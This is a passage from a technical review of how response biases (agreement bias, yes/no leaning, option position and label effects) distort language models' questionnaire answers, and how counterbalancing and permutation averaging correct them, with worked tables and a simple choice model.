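A model with a trait level of 4 that misreads 30% of the reversed items would appear to have a *b* of 0.3, although it has no preference for either end of the scale. On a trait where its true level was 2, the same mistake would give a *b* of −0.3. Agreement bias and layout preferences should have the same sign on both traits. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within an inventory, which counts against misreading as the main explanation. They also repeated the analysis without the reverse-keyed personality items that contain a negation, and the correlations changed by −0.03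 to +0.08.

Reversed items may still be harder for some models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point of a scale instead of text. Most spread their probabilities more evenly on reverse-keyed items. The difference was largest for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, whose normalized entropy rose from 0.47 on forward-keyed items to 0.66 on reverse-keyed ones. The models were imitating employees, so the result doesn't describe their own default answers.

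Meyer and colleagues count each size of a model as a separate respondent because each was trained separately. But models from the same family share much of their training data and methods, so 56 models provide less information than 56 unrelated respondents would, and the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Evidence that models endorse contradictory statements goes back to 2023, when Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality questionnaire (*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*). The models often agreed with items for both introversion and extraversion. The researchers measured "agree bias" as the average recoded score on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed ones. In the notation above, that is (*θ* + *b*) − (*θ* − *b*), or 2*b*.

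GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, so its *b* was 0.3. The other two models had agree biases of about 1.5, so their *b* was about 0.75. Roughly a million people who took the same test online had an average agree bias close to zero. GPT-4 was still within the human distribution, with a higher agree bias than 89% of respondents. All three models are long out of date.

By the equations, a model's average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are both above the midpoint only if *b* is larger than the distance between the model's trait and the midpoint. With a *b* of 0.75, a model whose trait is 3.5 would average 4.25 on forward-keyed items and 3.25 on reverse-keyed ones, so it would lean toward agreeing with both. With a trait of 4 and the same *b*, it would average 4.75 and 2.75, and its answers would no longer look contradictory even though the bias is just as large.

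All three of these models leaned toward agreement. In the larger sample of Meyer and colleagues, some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement. They take this as evidence that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is not the main cause, since sycophancy should push every model toward agreement. The argument is reasonable for the differences between models, but it doesn't rule out a shared push toward agreement, because the variance share excludes any bias that all models have in common.

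### Leaning toward yes or no

Yes/no questions allow a similar test. If half of the correct answers are "Yes", a model without a preference for either word should say "Yes" about as often as "No", assuming it makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 questions, such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. Each model's bias score was its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "Yes" minus its accuracy on those whose correct answer was "No". Fifteen models leaned toward "Yes" and fourteen toward "No", with scores from +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Only nine models scored above 50% accuracy on both kinds of question.

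Some of the apparent leaning comes from negated questions such as "Is it false that...?" The table shows the share of "Yes" answers, calculated from their accuracy figures. This share should be 50% in every cell.

| Model | "Yes" to plain questions | "Yes" to negated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 31% |
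| GPT-5.4-mini | 39% | 26% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 25% | 15% |

Qwen3-0.6B and Granite lean toward the same answer on plain and negated questions, as expected if they favour one word. Opus and the large Gemma model have no preference on plain questions, so their overall lean toward "No" comes from how they handle negation. The form of the negation matters too. Opus said "Yes" to 10% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 66% of logically equivalent ones that used "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. These models answered with little or no reasoning, so the results may not hold when models reason more before answering.

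Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models classification tasks based on legal texts, with several wordings of each question. A neutral version might ask whether a contract clause is valid or void. Others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" He concluded that, in English, the models favour "No" whether it means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

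His counts don't support that conclusion well. For the "disagree" version, he compared the number of "No" answers with how often the model chose the second option, "void", in the neutral version. But "No, I don't disagree" means the clause is valid, so the right comparison is with the first option. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version but said "No" to the "disagree" version only 1,390 times, far too few for a model that favours "No".

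Combining the two opposite wordings gives a better test. A model that responds to content alone should answer "Yes" to one wording whenever it answers "No" to the other, so its average "Yes" rate across the two should be 50%. The table is calculated from Braun's English counts.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree...?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree...?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
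| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the five models leaned toward "Yes" in English and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. All five leaned toward "Yes" in Polish, and the results in German were mixed. It isn't clear that the models preferred the word itself, because the instructions always named "Yes" before "No". Braun found that the models rejected the first option more often when a neutral question became a yes/no question. That could reflect a preference for "No", or the first option could have benefited from its position in the neutral version.

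A preference for "No" can also look like caution. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a rule to score how much each tool would help or harm, from −3 to +3, and estimated the threshold score at which a model would say "Yes" half the time. A high threshold suggests reluctance to act. They then asked 16 of the models reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", to which "No" means the tool should be used. Real reluctance to act keeps the threshold high in both versions, whereas a preference for "No" raises it in the original version and lowers it in the reversed one.

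For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, the preference for "No" accounted for 3 to 4 points on this scale, and the threshold without it was within a point of zero, so their apparent caution was mostly a preference for that word. The other twelve models remained reluctant to act after the correction. A model can therefore have both a bias toward one answer and a real disposition, and opposite wordings can separate the two.

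### Whether the items suit language models

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that language models may answer a balanced questionnaire inconsistently because its items don't suit them. An item such as "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life. Models might show stable traits on more suitable items, or they might have none. The researchers leave both possibilities open and warn against concluding too early that models lack dispositions.

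For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about language model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 used an agreement scale, and about half of those were reverse-keyed. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, including verbosity and guardedness, with alpha of at least 0.93. These high alphas might seem to contradict the finding that consistency disappears on balanced scales.

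The two results are hard to compare, because Contreras kept only the 100 items that fitted the factors well and aligned each one by the sign of its correlation with its factor. If a bias toward agreement made a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item rise together, this procedure would score them in the same direction, and the bias would raise alpha instead of lowering it. A single bias couldn't easily produce five distinct factors, so the items probably capture something besides this bias. Checking whether reverse-keyed items had the opposite sign to forward-keyed ones within each factor would show how much.

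Even with better items, the models' answers didn't describe their behaviour well. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on the same five qualities, the average correlation between ratings and self-descriptions was 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but its confidence interval included zero. For guardedness, where the human ratings were most reliable, it was −0.14. Replacing items written for humans with items written for models may give more consistent profiles without making them more accurate.

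### Reversing the scale on half the items

Writing good reverse-keyed items takes a lot of work, and the opposite of a statement isn't always obvious. Meyer and colleagues propose an easier method, which they haven't tested, of keeping the statements as they are and reversing the response scale on half of them. Reversing the scale on every item doesn't help, because a layout preference then pushes all the scores in the other direction.

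The proposal would remove only part of the bias. Reversing half of the scales would cancel the layout preference *s*, because it would raise agreement on some items and lower it on others. The agreement bias *a* would remain, because it has the same effect on every item. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical model with a trait of 3.2, an agreement bias of 0.2 and a layout preference of 0.5.

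| Statements | Items with a reversed scale | Expected score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forward-keyed | None | *θ* + *a* + *s* | 3.9 |
| All forward-keyed | All | *θ* + *a* − *s* | 2.9 |
| All forward-keyed | Half | *θ* + *a* | 3.4 |
| Half reverse-keyed | None | *θ* | 3.2 |
| Half reverse-keyed | Half of each keying | *θ* | 3.2 |
| Half reverse-keyed | Only the reverse-keyed ones | *θ* + *s* | 3.7 |

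In the last row, reversing the scale makes a balanced questionnaire worse. A high answer now raises the trait score on every item, so a preference for high numbers or late positions no longer cancels out. Researchers who use both methods can avoid this by reversing the scale on half of the forward-keyed items and half of the reverse-keyed ones.

The method would work best for models whose bias comes mostly from the layout, and the same data would identify those models. If all items are forward-worded and scale directions are assigned at random, half the difference between the average converted answers in the two directions estimates *s*, but it can't be used to estimate *a*.

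## Why the effects vary with the question and the model

Rearranging the options changes only some of a model's answers, and the effect can differ greatly between models on the same questions. The letter priors of Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a bias matters most when the model has only a weak preference. A simple choice model with separate terms for position and label makes this precise.

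### Adding up content, position and label

Suppose each option has a score with three parts:

> score = content preference + position term + label term

An option's score is the sum of a content preference, which depends on what the option means, a position term, which depends on its place in the list, and a label term, which depends on its letter or number. The model chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score, so the log-odds between two options (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the difference between their scores. This is the equation of Zheng and colleagues in logarithmic form, with their prior for each letter split into the position and label terms.

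For two options, X and Y, let *c* be the advantage of X's content, *p* the advantage of coming first, and *l* the advantage of the letter A. If the letters stay in alphabetical order, the log-odds of choosing X are

> X listed first: *c* + *p* + *l*
>
> X listed second: *c* − *p* − *l*

The table shows the results for *p* = 1 and *l* = 0. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Content advantage of X | Probability of X when first | Probability of X when second | Difference |
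|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 46 points |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 45 points |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 38 points |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 22 points |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 4 points |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.6 points |

The bias is the same in every row, but it barely changes the firm answer in the bottom row and reverses the weak one in the second. A researcher who records only the likelier answer will see a flip whenever *c* is smaller in size than *p* + *l*. A flip rate of 20% could therefore come from a large bias in a model with firm preferences or a small bias in a model with weak ones.

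Probabilities can separate the two cases. Half the sum of the log-odds in the two orders gives *c*, and half the difference gives *p* + *l*. In the second row, the log-odds are 1.3 and −0.7, so *c* is 0.3 and *p* + *l* is 1.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) applies a similar statistical model to language models that judge which of two candidates is better. The position term can be estimated from the comparisons because a candidate can appear in either position. But the comparisons can't separate a candidate's quality from a bias toward a fixed feature, such as its elaborateness, because the candidate has that feature in both positions. In 48 sets of real judgements, the data contained no information for separating the two, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The content term for a questionnaire option may likewise include a preference for certain wording, which reordering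 the options won't reveal.

Five-point scales are especially sensitive to option order, because a model may score the two agreeing answers well above the rest but close to each other. Suppose the content scores from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree" are 0, 1, 3, 5 and 4.8, and the position terms rise evenly from 0 for the first place to 1 for the last. With "Strongly agree" at the bottom, it is the most likely answer and the mean is 4.42. With the list reversed, "Agree" is the most likely answer and the mean is 4.19. In both orders, about nine out of ten replies are "Agree" or "Strongly agree".

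Position and label biases don't always simply add together. In Brucks and Toubia's study, GPT-4's position effect was much larger with symbols than with letters, so the position term depended on the labels. The additive model is therefore more useful for reasoning about one format at a time than for applying a bias estimate from one format to another.

### Law-school questions and nuclear policy

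If firm answers hide position effects, frontier models should show little bias on questions they can reliably solve. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from past American law-school admission tests, first with the five options in their original order and then shuffled. All eight models write out their reasoning before answering. Shuffling didn't significantly change any model's accuracy. Among the six larger models, the share of answers that switched between right and wrong ranged from 0.5% (GPT-5) to 6.2% (QwQ-32B).

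These models had firm answers. GPT-5 was correct about 99% of the time, and in a separate test it gave the same answer in all five runs for 92.8% of the questions. The absence of detectable bias therefore doesn't show that the position term is zero, because a term of 1 would hardly move answers with a content advantage of 6.

The two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave the same answer in all five runs on only 35% and 45% of questions, so they were often unsure. Shuffling the options changed whether they were right on 30% and 25% of questions. Yet neither model detectably favoured any letter, and with this many questions, the test would probably have detected a letter chosen four percentage points more often than its fair share.

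Ku cites the near-equal numbers of gains and losses as evidence that these models answer randomly rather than by position. This is weak evidence, because a model that favours the first option would also show near-equal numbers. It gains when a correct answer moves to the top and loses when one moves away from it, and a random shuffle makes both moves about equally often. The even letter counts are better evidence of random answering.

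Ordinary randomness may explain most of the changes. If five runs don't all agree, at least four of the ten possible pairs differ. For the 7-billion-parameter model, at least 26% of pairs of runs with the same prompt would therefore disagree, not far below the 30% that changed after shuffling. Weak preferences reveal a position bias only if the model already has one.

Results are more mixed on questions with no correct answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 scenarios. They varied the states and the framing to make 9,514 prompts and ran each five times, with the options in a new random order every time. The table compares how evenly the models' choices were spread across positions in the list with how often their answers agreed.

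| Decision | Options | Even share per place | Most uneven result in any model | Same answer in all five runs, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 5 | 20% | Shares from 16.5% to 22.7% | 43% |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear program | 3 | 33.3% | 38.7% | 63% |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | 2 | 50% | 65.3% | 65% |
| Whether to pursue nuclear weapons | 2 | 50% | 50.2% | 99% |

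The last row fits the choice model, but the even split was almost guaranteed because nearly every answer rejected nuclear weapons and random ordering put that option first about half the time. The split shows that the answers were firm, but it gives no information about the position term.

Llama 4 Maverick had the most uneven result on arms control, choosing the second option 65.3% of the time. It therefore chose an option about 31 percentage points more often when that option came second than when it came first. Jensen and colleagues don't consider the position results a major concern. That is reasonable for their own averages, since they randomized the order, but a 31-point effect could change the conclusion of a study with one fixed order.

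On arms control, the two models with no detectable position preference, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-4.7, also most often gave the same answer in all five runs (86% and 77% of prompts, against 49% for Llama). This seems to fit the expectation that firmer models show less position bias. The evidence is partly circular, however, because the option order changed from run to run, so a position preference would itself make a model's answers disagree. Repeating each prompt in a fixed order would give an independent measure of firmness.

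Firmness also can't explain the difference between arms control and escalation. The escalation answers were the least consistent, yet the models chose the five positions almost equally often. The larger number of options doesn't fully explain this. If Llama's bias on arms control applied to one of five options that it would otherwise choose equally often, the favoured position would get about 32% of choices, not the observed 22.7%. The expected share would be lower if Llama rarely chose some options in any position, but the position term probably also differs between the two kinds of question.

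Research on models as judges supports the link more directly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that position bias is strongest when the candidate answers are close in quality, citing work by Shi and colleagues from 2024.

### Different flip rates on the same choices

Models can differ greatly even when the questions are identical. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. The study covered all 496 pairs of 32 qualities, in both orders and under eight framings of the question. The models answered with a single letter and had reasoning turned off.

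| Model | Flip rate | Position-bias score | Share of flips toward the favoured place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.8% | 0.07 | 69% |
| Gemma4-31B | 19.8% | 0.11 | 78% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.8% | 0.36 | 91% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 46.2% | 0.45 | 99% |

The position-bias score is 0 if position makes no difference and 1 if the model always chooses the same position. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the score is the difference between the two positions' shares of all choices. When swapping the options flips a model's choice, the model has picked the same position in both orders. The score therefore equals the flip rate if every flip favours the same position, and is 0 if the flips divide evenly between the two.

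Almost all of Claude's flips favored the same position, as a constant position bias would produce. GPT-5.6-Terra's flips went in both directions, so many may come from random variation or from features of particular pairs. Yazan describes GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma as close to order-invariant, which fits their low bias scores better than their flip rates, since nearly one in five choices still depended on the order. The first option was always labeled A, so these figures cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the label.

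Claude's higher flip rate could come from a stronger bias than GPT-5.6-Terra's or from weaker preferences among these qualities. Yazan recorded only one reply per order, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations for a given pair of qualities.

Many of the qualities are similar, which might make some flips unavoidable. Yazan took them from five published questionnaires and sorted them into six groups, such as moral qualities and self-esteem. Only 83 of the 496 pairs (17%) contain two qualities from the same group. Even if Claude flipped on all 83, it must also have flipped on about a third of the pairs from different groups, so near-synonyms can't explain all the flips.

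The overall rankings were still fairly stable, with 26 significant changes in 384 comparisons between framings. A model can be unreliable on many individual choices and still consistently rank honesty above pride.

### Model size, examples and reasoning

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* tested how model size and prompting affect bias on MMLU by placing every correct answer under A, then B, then C, then D. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst accuracy across the four placements. These gaps combine position and label effects.

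| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning first after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
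| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The study concludes that larger models are much less biased. The smallest model is clearly the most biased, but the trend is weak from 8 billion parameters upward. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters) had five times the gap of DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion).

Adding worked examples to the prompt made three models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, much more biased. The study suggests that this may have happened because the examples' correct answers were not spread evenly over the letters. Researchers who show a model a sample answer before a questionnaire run the same risk.

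Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models when the prompt contained no examples. It made no difference for GPT-5.2 and increased the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less biased when the researchers turned on its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The researchers call thinking models almost immune to position bias, but their evidence on multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models, and one of these, DeepSeek-V4, had little bias to remove.

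Larger model size and reasoning could reduce bias by lowering the position term. They could also help the model find the correct answer, which would raise the content advantage, so that the same position term would change fewer answers. The accuracy gaps can't show which explanation is right, but the differences between languages fit the second. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. A model is probably less sure of the answers in some languages than in others, though unfamiliar formatting could also contribute.

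Reasoning can make a model more certain of a fact, but a question about whether it likes parties may have no answer for it to work out. If reasoning helps only by making answers firmer, it may help much less with personality and value items. Meyer and colleagues found a weak relation between model size and directional response bias, which is consistent with this.

Reasoning can also increase order effects. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judgements of the same two texts in both orders. Leaving out step-by-step reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference between the two judgements, even where it increased the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives more weight to large differences, so the models had fewer extreme reversals without reasoning. Writing an argument may turn a model's slight initial preference for the first text into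 a confident verdict. However, when the models ranked a whole list, they showed the least position bias if they made pairwise comparisons first, so the type of reasoning may matter.

*Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 models could judge people's personalities from short videos, using multiple-choice questions with six options. It measured how unevenly each model chose among the six letters by taking the standard deviation of their shares. This was 0.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10.2 for GPT-4o-mini and 19.5 for MiniCPM-o 2.6. A model that chose one letter about 60% of the time and the other five equally often would score 19.5. Chance alone would give about half a point even if a model had no letter preference, so GPT-5.5's choices were almost as even as could be expected.

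Models with more uneven letter shares were less accurate, with a correlation of about −0.68. Kang and colleagues suggest using uneven shares as a simple warning sign of poor performance. The choice model predicts this correlation, since letter bias has more influence on a model's choice when the model can't find the right answer. But the correlation is partly built in, because a model that nearly always chooses one letter can't score well on questions whose correct answers are spread over six letters.

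The models that can reason explicitly averaged 52.2% on these questions, compared with 33.9% for the others. Kang and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to reasoning, because the two groups also differ in size, family and generation.

### Whether a flip means indifference

A model that answers "A" whichever option is labelled A may have no preference between the two options, or it may have a preference that the prompt failed to bring out. The difference matters for scoring, because an indifferent model should be placed at the midpoint and one with a weak preference slightly to one side.

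In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argue that order effects reflect indifference between the options. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They ran each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and then tested whether a single ranking could predict the choices. Larger models were more decisive, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X). *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) had found that models often contradicted themselves in this way and that adding or removing irrelevant alternatives changed their preferences.

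Order effects remained when a model had no confident preference between the two options. In these cases, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows only A or B. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders when it was $10,000, but at $3,000 it answered A in both orders.

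The example is good evidence that an order effect on one choice can coexist with meaningful preferences on others, but it is weaker evidence of indifference. In the choice model, GPT-4o would answer A in both orders whenever its preference between the car and a sum of money is weaker than its bias towards A. If it prefers more money to less, it can value only one of those sums exactly as much as the car. If it also answered A in both orders at $4,000, it would seem indifferent between the car and each of two sums, even though it prefers the larger sum to the smaller. Philosophers use similar reasoning, known as the small-improvement argument, to show that someone may lack a preference between two things without valuing them equally.

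Their other main evidence is that averaging over both orders helped the fitted rankings predict held-out choices. But averaging should help under either interpretation, because it removes a constant lean toward A whether the underlying preference is zero or just weak. The results do establish that flips occur where preferences are weaker than the bias, which is compatible with both views.

A model may prefer one of two answers that appear tied, and a different measurement can reveal that preference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so many pairs tied. The researchers then asked it to compare 7,000 pairs directly and allowed it to answer "TIE". On the 3,662 pairs that had tied but had a better answer by the study's reference standard, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9% of the time,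 with 78.5% accuracy. The original ties came from coarse scores, not order effects.

A model may also change its answer when the options are reordered because it would choose neither of them. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their nuclear prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The models' choices also depended most on position in the arms-control prompts. Placing a model that would choose conditional cooperation at the midpoint between cooperating and refusing would wrongly suggest that it is indifferent about arms control.

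*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests another explanation. It tested models on pairs of items, on subjects such as country populations and the humour of jokes, using both orders, several wordings and random labels. Several underlying rankings predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. A model might judge jokes by cleverness in one reply and by kindness in another, so its answers could conflict even if it had a clear preference by each standard.

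One way to help separate these explanations is to offer "no preference" as a third option, as *The Order Effect* (2025) did when it asked models to compare two answers in both orders. If flips express indifference, the model should choose "no preference" on most of the pairs that flipped before. If it keeps choosing the same letter, bias is more likely. The position of the new option also needs to vary, since it might lead a model to favour or avoid that option.

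Another experiment is to improve one option slightly, for instance by adding $50 to the $3,000. An indifferent model should then choose the money in both orders. A biased model will keep changing its choice with the order until the improvement outweighs the bias, and that improvement measures the bias in dollars. A model that can't compare the two options might also keep changing its choice, so this result is evidence against indifference but doesn't prove bias.

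The most practical test is to compare each quality in a pair with the other 30. If a model finds the two equally attractive, they should win about equally often. If one wins far more often but the model's choice between the two still flips, the direct comparison has probably missed a real preference. Yazan has published the responses, so researchers could check this for the nearly half of Claude-Sonnet-5's choices that flipped.

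## How counterbalancing and permutation averaging work

In counterbalancing, a researcher presents each item in several arrangements so that every option takes each place or label equally often. Comparing the answers can show that they depend on the layout. Permutation averaging combines the model's answers to each item across the arrangements to produce a corrected score. A preference for first place helps each option in turn, so it no longer favours one over the others.

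### From arrangements to an average

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write out the item once for each arrangement of its options.
2. Put each version to the model in a fresh conversation, and record its answer or the probabilities of the labels.
3. Convert each answer from a label back to the content that the label stood for in that arrangement.
4. Average over the arrangements, option by option.

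The table gives invented results for an item with three options. In each new prompt, the top option moves to the bottom and the others move up one place.

| Prompt | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree, 60% | Neither, 25% | Disagree, 15% |
| 2 | Neither, 45% | Disagree, 20% | Agree, 35% |
| 3 | Disagree, 31% | Agree, 46% | Neither, 23% |

The average for "Agree" is (60 + 35 + 46)/3 = 47%, compared with 31% for "Neither" and 22% for "Disagree". A researcher who used only the first prompt would have reported 60% agreement. Averaging each column gives about 45% for A, 30% for B and 24% for C, so the replies also show a bias toward A or toward the top of the list.

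The letters in this example stay in alphabetical order while the options move, so every option appears in each position and with each letter. Averaging therefore balances position and label effects together, and the researcher doesn't need to know which one caused the bias. If each option keeps its own number, as when "Strongly agree" is always 5, reordering balances only position, and a preference for high numbers remains in the average. *QSTN* reverses the options but keeps the numbers in place, so using both directions gives each end of the scale both the high and the low number.

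A researcher has to vary option labels and option order independently to estimate their effects separately. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) does this in a task where models judge which of two texts shows more of a quality such as emotional intensity.

### Choosing the arrangements

Researchers rarely use every possible order, because the number grows so quickly. The table compares the main schemes.

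| Scheme | Prompts per item with 4, 5 and 7 options | What it balances | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 24, 120, 5,040 | Places, and which options come before which | No imbalance in order |
| Rotations | 4, 5, 7 | Places | Most options keep the same neighbours |
| Rotations of the list and of its reverse | 8, 10, 14 | Places, and the direction of the list | Some options are never neighbours |
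| Random orders | Any number | Everything, but only on average | Chance imbalances on single items |
| Two directions | 2, 2, 2 | First place against last, second against second-last | A preference for the ends or for the middle |

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured how much order sensitivity remains after averaging over rotations. They gave two small Qwen3 models 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions, using the four rotations of each list and the four rotations of its reverse. Between single prompts from the two sets, the chosen option differed in 42% of cases for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 28% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The averages of the two sets still favoured different options on 19% and 15% of questions, respectively. Each option appeared in every position in both sets, so these models must also react to something about the order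 besides position, such as which option comes just before another.

Using only some of the rotations also leaves part of the position effect. Suppose a model favours the first option and a researcher uses the orders ABCD and BCDA, where each letter stands for an option's content. A and B each come first once but C and D never do, so the average still favours A and B.

Listing a scale in both directions needs the fewest orderings and is the usual scheme for surveys. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* flipped the scale for half of the samples for each question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* shows what this scheme can cancel when the researcher multiplies an option's probabilities in the two directions. Each place then gets the average of its own advantage and that of its mirror image, with first paired with last and second with second-last. A steady decline from top to bottom, such as advantages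 of 3, 1, −1 and −3, cancels completely. An advantage for first place alone, such as 3, −1, −1 and −1, cancels only partly, leaving 1, −1, −1 and 1.

If a model favours only the first option on an agreement scale, averaging its answers over the original and reversed orders would make it seem to favour both "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". Its score would no longer lean toward agreement or disagreement, but its views would look stronger than they are. On four-option knowledge questions, this kind of averaging left about half of the spread in models' preferences between answer letters.

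With five random orders of five options, any given option has a 33% chance of never coming first. But if the researcher draws new orders for each item, these gaps fall on different options and mostly cancel in a score that covers many items.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) compared balanced and random orders on something close to a rating scale. Six models scored texts from 1 to 5 using a guide that described each score, and the researchers varied the order of the five descriptions. Averages over ten random orders agreed with human ratings about as well as averages over ten balanced ones, with no clear difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. Most of the models needed fewer than ten orders. In the models that benefited from averaging, about two-thirds of the improvement came with the first three orders and 85% with the first five.

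Some apparent order effects are random variation, which a researcher can measure by asking the same question twice with the options in the same order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* measured this in three recent OpenAI models on MMLU questions. Answers from gpt-6.1-sol differed 1.6% of the time between two different orders and 1.7% of the time between two runs of the same order. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered (21.0%) than when the order stayed the same (16.8%). Averaging over orders would therefore remove little bias from the other two models, at least on knowledge questions.

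*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, then reversed both the order of the list and the meaning of the numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 10.5% of its ratings when the scale was reversed and none when the same prompt was repeated. GPT-5.4 changed 10.0% of its ratings on reversal and 5.0% on repetition. Reversal caused significantly more changes than repetition in six of the ten models.

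The number of prompts is a smaller obstacle for questionnaires than for large knowledge tests. A 300-item inventory with five options takes 1,500 prompts with rotations and 36,000 with all 120 orders. Both totals are smaller than the number Rupprecht and colleagues used for their simulated interviews.

### Why averages drift toward even shares

Averaging across orders keeps a position bias from favoring either option, but the bias can still make the averaged preference weaker. In the additive choice model, suppose option X has a content advantage *c* of 1 over option Y in log-odds, and whichever option comes first gains an advantage *p* of 1. The model then chooses X with a probability of 0.88 when X is first and 0.50 when it is second, for an average of 0.69. Without the position effect, the probability would be 0.73.

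The loss occurs because probabilities can't rise above 1. Coming first raises the probability of X by 15 points, from 0.73 to 0.88, but coming second lowers it by 23 points, from 0.73 to 0.50. The two changes have the same size in log-odds but not in probability. In general, the average is

> average probability of X = 1/2 + sinh(*c*) / (2[cosh(*c*) + cosh(*p*)])

where sinh and cosh are the hyperbolic sine and cosine. The value of cosh(*p*) grows with the size of the position term whichever place it favours, so a larger bias always brings the average closer to one half. The table shows this for *c* = 1.

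| Position term *p* | X first | X second | Average of probabilities | Probability from average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

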